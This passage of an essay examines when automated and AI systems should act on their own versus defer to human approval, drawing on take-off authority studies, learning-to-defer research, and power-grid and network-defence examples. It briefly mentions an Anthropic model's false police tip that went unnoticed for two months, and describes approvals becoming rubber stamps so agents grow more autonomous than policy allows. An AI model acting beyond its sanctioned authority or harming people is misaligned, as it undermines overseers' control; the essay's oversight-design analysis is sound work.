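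In the last case, an automatic system following the rule continues the take-off, while a pilot who reads "engine failure" may start to brake. Inagaki found that, in theory, a display showing "Go" or "Abort" would remove the automatic system's advantage in this case. In a flight simulator, though, some pilots with full authority overran the runway even with this display. No overruns occurred when the computer could take over.

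V1 is a "last time to decide" expressed as a speed, and *r* falls as the aircraft approaches it. Who should have authority can therefore change during a single take-off, so a label such as "human in the loop" is too crude for the whole system. Inagaki rejects the principle that people must always have final authority unless an analysis of the task supports it. His analysis dealt with a known failure and two known responses, but an AI agent facing a strange combination of faults may have no equivalent of V1 and no reliable estimate of what each response would do.

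### Learning to defer, and the cost of waiting

Machine-learning researchers use the term "learning to defer" for training a program to choose between deciding a case itself and passing it to a human expert. David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020 did the founding work. Their programs learned from labelled examples both how to make predictions and when to pass a case on.

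*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that the classical version of learning to defer assumes that asking a human carries a fixed penalty and brings an immediate answer. These assumptions are unrealistic in an emergency and on a social network. The paper cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In the paper's model, an algorithm immediately keeps or removes each post and may also send it for review, and a wrong decision does more harm the longer it stands.

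Their algorithm sends a post for human review if the expected harm of relying on the AI alone exceeds the delay the review would cause for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They proved that relying only on AI or only on people can cause extra losses that grow at least in proportion to how long posts stay visible. The limit on their algorithm's extra losses grows with the square root of that time, so if posts stay visible 100 times longer, the limit rises only tenfold. The proof assumes that reviewers always recognise the true harm of a post.

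Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to language models. Their program should ask an expert when the chance that its answer is correct falls below this threshold:

**1 − (cost of asking now) / (cost of a wrong answer)**

Asking a human a question can delay later questions, and the program should count that delay when deciding whether to ask. Suppose a wrong answer does 10 units of harm. If asking does 1 unit, the program should ask whenever it is less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the harm from asking to 4 units, the program should ask only when it is less than 60% likely to be right. Delays grow quickly as the queue gets longer. When experts finish at most one question per round, clearing four waiting questions involves ten times as much total waiting as clearing one.

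Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematical and medical questions. On the medical ones, considering the queue greatly reduced losses when experts were slow, but made no difference when they always answered before the next question arrived. The method assumes that experts are always right and that the losses are known. It also assumes that losses grow gradually during a wait, while a power line may disconnect suddenly after 20 minutes.

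A fixed deadline works differently, as a test on a simulated conveyor belt shows. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a program had 400 milliseconds to reject each defective part before it passed automatically. An exact decision rule cost 0.03 per part with any delay up to 380 milliseconds. A less accurate learned program cost 0.84 more per part even with no delay. From 400 milliseconds onwards, both cost 7.52 per part because every decision came too late. A human reviewer's extra accuracy is similarly worthless if the answer arrives after the deadline.

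Newer research also allows for changes in the expert's performance. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers who improve as they warm up and get worse as they tire, so the AI may have to take over some cases late in a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also studies experts whose reliability changes during the work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that requesting more approvals can make a system less safe, because each request makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one without checking.

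In the formula, careless approval means a higher *e*. If *e* rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in the second case, the threshold for acting at once falls from about 90% to 53%. It falls because asking has become nearly useless, even though the action is no safer. An organisation in this position should send people fewer questions before it considers giving the AI more authority.

Agents can ask fewer questions by first searching for answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines agents that rely on the same busy person for answers. In one example, an agent asks immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. In an emergency, each search also uses up time the person needs to answer, so an agent with a short deadline should ask earlier than it would under this rule.

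### More choices than acting or asking

Many emergencies allow a safer response than either of the two in the formula.

**The AI can act at once and let an operator reverse the action.** Suppose a needless action does 50 units of harm if it stays in place but only 5 if someone undoes it quickly, and an operator quickly undoes 80% of needless actions. The average *F* falls from 50 to 14. With *r* still at 0.38, the threshold for acting at once drops from about 42% to 17%. This works only if the operator can tell that the action was needless and undoing it restores the earlier state. Reconnecting a computer takes a moment, but a factory whose furnace cooled during a power cut may need days to recover.

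**An AI can ask for approval and say what it will do if nobody answers.** *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, gives each approval request a deadline. If the deadline passes without an answer, the system takes a safe default action set by policy. Inagaki ran computer simulations of a car whose radar detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard. A system that only warned the driver had significantly more accidents than one that also braked if the driver did not respond in time. It also had more accidents than one that warned and braked at the same time.

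A default can also give control to someone who isn't ready for it. Inagaki's example is a lane-keeping system that detects that the driver has stopped steering, perhaps from drowsiness, and announces that it will hand over control in a few seconds. If the driver is asleep, no one will be steering after the handover. Silence may mean the person agrees, is busy or never saw the message, so the default must be acceptable in all three cases.

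The system also needs a rule for approvals that arrive after conditions have changed. *LAVQA* (2025), a project on remote help for self-driving cars, evaluates whether a command will be safe when it takes effect, rather than when the remote operator chooses it. A grid operator may likewise approve disconnecting a line just before another one fails. The system should check the approved action against the latest measurements before carrying it out, and ask again if the situation has changed.

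**Take a smaller holding action.** A holding action slows the emergency so that a person has time to decide. Suppose an emergency is 50% likely, a needless full response costs 50, and a person without extra time would approve in time in 38% of real emergencies. A holding action that costs 1 raises this to 95%. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected losses are:

| Response | Expected loss |
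|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 |
| Ask without a holding action | 38 |
| Take the full action at once | 30 |
| Take the holding action, then ask | 13 |

The example assumes that the holding action really stops the damage from growing and causes none of its own.

Moving to a **safe state**, where one exists, can help even if nobody knows the cause of the problem. For example, a laboratory robot can stop moving. Dai and colleagues describe a gradual version in which a first breach of a limit narrows what the system may do, and repeated breaches make it operate more conservatively. If the risk remains high, the system needs a person's approval before acting. A grid cannot simply stop, so its designers have to define a safe state for each task, such as returning a controller to fixed settings that engineers have tested.

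An organisation can consider these options in a fixed order for each action:

1. Calculate the last time to decide, and test whether even slow operators answer before then. If they do, the AI asks.
2. If they don't, look for a holding action that would give them enough time.
3. If there is none, check whether the full action is cheap when needless and easy to undo. If so, the AI acts and a person can reverse it.
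4. If the action is costly or permanent, let the AI take it alone only for failures in which tests show that it helps, and only if *q* is above the threshold.
5. For any other failure, use a safe state. If none exists, call a person and keep the AI from trying untested remedies.

Following the fifth step means accepting that the AI will sometimes do nothing while the damage grows, because it is forbidden to take actions that might make an unfamiliar failure worse.

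### Applying the menu to a power grid

An AI system might be able to connect reactors to lower the voltage, or disconnect customers to relieve an overload. The table applies the formula to both of these actions and to two actions by another system, which defends a computer network. All the numbers are invented, and *e* is 0.2 and *M* is 100 in every row.

| Action | a | F | r | Act at once if q exceeds |
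|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect one reactor | 0.8 | 2 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Disconnect a block of customers | 0.6 | 30 | 0.8 | 67% |
| Isolate one computer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Isolate a whole site | 0.5 | 80 | 0.7 | 81% |

Connecting a reactor is a good candidate for action without approval because operators may have only seconds to respond, a needless connection usually does little harm on a healthy grid, and operators can disconnect the reactor again. After comparing several instruments and waiting out normal voltage swings, the system should connect one reactor and measure its effect before connecting the next. If the voltage doesn't fall as predicted, the system should stop and call the operator. Acting in small steps thus provides evidence about *a* while there is still time to change course.

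Checking after every step takes time. If the system connected one reactor every five seconds, it could connect only four in the 22 seconds Spanish operators had after the first large disconnection. Engineers could allow larger steps when the voltage is climbing quickly, but a mistake would then do more damage before anyone noticed it. It is better to act earlier, while small steps are still enough.

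Disconnecting customers needs stricter limits. When frequency falls within seconds, relays already disconnect customers by fixed rules, and an AI system adds little benefit and introduces new ways to fail. AI is more useful when an overload develops over minutes. If a line will disconnect in 20 minutes, for example, the AI could draw on a battery to slow the heating, then ask the operator to choose a remedy.

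GridOptions is one example of how an AI might ask operators for a decision. It gives them evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, also describe a proposed assistant that would alert operators in advance when it has little confidence in its actions, so that they can follow the problem before they have to decide.

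If the operator doesn't answer by the last time to decide, the AI could by default disconnect the smallest block of customers needed to keep the line from failing. Managers would have approved the list of blocks beforehand and excluded hospitals. The AI should do this only if voltage and frequency match an overload that engineers have tested. If the voltage is already too high, *a* may be negative, so the AI should leave customers connected and call a second operator. A simple monitor outside the AI, as in runtime assurance, can enforce these conditions.

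### Applying the menu to a computer network

Suppose an AI system defends a power company's computers against intruders. Malicious software can spread to many machines before an engineer reads the first alert, while cutting off one office computer interrupts an employee's work for perhaps half an hour. The AI should usually isolate the computer immediately, keep a copy of the evidence, and let an engineer reconnect it.

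Isolating the computer that runs a control room's alarms could leave operators as poorly informed as those in Ohio in 2003. The company should list such computers in advance and let the AI isolate one only after a person approves or a tested backup takes over. It also has to limit how many computers the AI may isolate in an hour, because otherwise the AI could isolate a whole site one computer at a time without asking.

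Isolating a whole site is far more disruptive, since it might stop engineers from monitoring dozens of substations. It is also less certain to help, because the intruder may already be elsewhere. As a holding action, the AI could block the site's internet connections and suspend suspicious accounts, while leaving the links that operators use to control equipment. The on-call engineer could then decide within, say, 15 minutes whether to isolate the site.

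If the engineer doesn't answer, the AI could by default keep the partial block in place and call someone else. A full cut-off might be a reasonable default for an office, but not for a site that operators need in order to keep the grid running. Staff should also practice operating each site without its network, so that a needless isolation causes less disruption.

Unlike a storm or broken equipment, an intruder who knows the rules can exploit them. The intruder can fake an attack to make the AI cut off a site, send hundreds of false alarms to tire the engineers, or block the messages that ask for approval. The chance that an alarm is real then depends partly on what the intruder wants the company to do. Requests for approval should therefore travel over a separate channel, and the AI should need evidence from more than one source before it cuts off a site.

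In a cyber-warfare scenario, Sharma and Pursiainen would have people set the goals, limits and escalation rules, with AI working only within them. AI could then isolate one computer automatically if people had set that limit beforehand. An attack across many sites also raises questions that no formula for a single action covers, such as which region to protect first.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

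For many decisions, rough estimates of *q*, *a* and *r* are enough, so the formula can be useful even if nobody knows them to within a few per cent. In the first case, if *r* is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and *F* anywhere from 2 to 10, the threshold for acting at once ranges from about 2% to 18%. If at least half of such alarms are real, the system should act whichever values in those ranges are correct. In the second case, with *r* between 0.9 and 0.98 and *F* between 30 and 70, the threshold ranges from 73% to 97%. If *q* is around 80%, the right choice depends on which values are correct, and it is safer to take a holding action or ask a person.

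Organisations can also measure some of the quantities. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject a proposal. It also describes testing whether reviewers notice harmless but clearly wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. Such tests give estimates of *r* and *e*, but the estimates are rough unless the tests are frequent, because a team that answers in time in all 20 drills could still miss up to about 14% of real emergencies.

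The system's own actions can make *q* harder to estimate. If an AI disconnects customers and the grid survives, nobody knows for certain whether it would have survived anyway. Saketos and colleagues face a similar problem, because their program gets feedback on its answers only when it asks an expert. If it overestimates its accuracy, it stops asking and the error is never corrected. They therefore start with the most pessimistic assumption about the program's accuracy and relax it only as experts' answers come in. A company could similarly give its AI little authority at first and have engineers review every automatic action after it is taken.

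None of this gives a reliable value of *a* for a failure that nobody has seen. The objection is strongest for such failures, and it is a reason to limit what the AI may do in unfamiliar conditions rather than guess *a*.

### If authority keeps growing

People also tend to give a machine more authority as they get used to it, as the experienced Claude Code users did when they approved fewer actions individually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a controlled version of this, in which organisations that deploy agents match oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action, and developers use an agent's performance record to decide when to relax approval requirements.

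Giving an AI more authority as it builds a good record is sensible if the record covers the same action in the same conditions. A thousand successful voltage corrections on calm days justify more authority over voltage on calm days, but they are poor evidence about disconnecting customers in a storm. An AI's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that when people approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than company policy states.

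An organisation should be as ready to withdraw an AI agent's authority as to extend it. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents' errors cluster, using records of programming agents and 950 runs of agents on tasks with competing goals. In both sets, statistical models that included recent errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. One error may therefore be a reason to watch an agent more closely for a while.

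Yan and colleagues then trained a program to decide when a person should take control and when the agent could have it back. In simulations, it did better than permanent human control or permanent autonomy. The simulations were built on the assumptions that checking makes further errors less likely and that supervisors notice incidents promptly. A rule that reacts to errors gives a person control too late if an error goes unnoticed for two months, as the false police tip by Anthropic's model did.

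A company can limit each permission to one action, with a maximum size and an expiry date, and revoke it automatically after an unexplained error. Someone who does not benefit from the AI's speed should approve any extension, using evidence from the conditions in which the AI will act.

### If accountability needs a person

Another objection is that a person must approve serious actions because a machine cannot answer for them in court or to the victims. But an operator who must approve an action within two seconds, without time to understand it, has responsibility without much real authority, and the approval may only provide someone to blame. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett describes a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation rules.

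Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. People in the first supervise individual decisions as they happen, those in the second look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and those in the third check that the organisation follows its legal duties. When an action is too fast for the first group to supervise, the other two can still be accountable for it. Engineers are already accountable in this way for a relay's settings. For an AI system, a named manager could sign each permission, including its limits and what the system does if nobody responds, and answer for the consequences.

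Holding people responsible for what they authorised in advance is harder if many people contributed to the model, its instructions and its permissions. The company therefore has to record who approved what, and on what evidence, before the AI gets any authority. A manager's approval is not enough for choices about whose interests matter most, such as which neighbourhoods lose heating first in a shortage. Regulators or elected officials should make these choices openly and in advance, even if a machine later has to carry them out within seconds.
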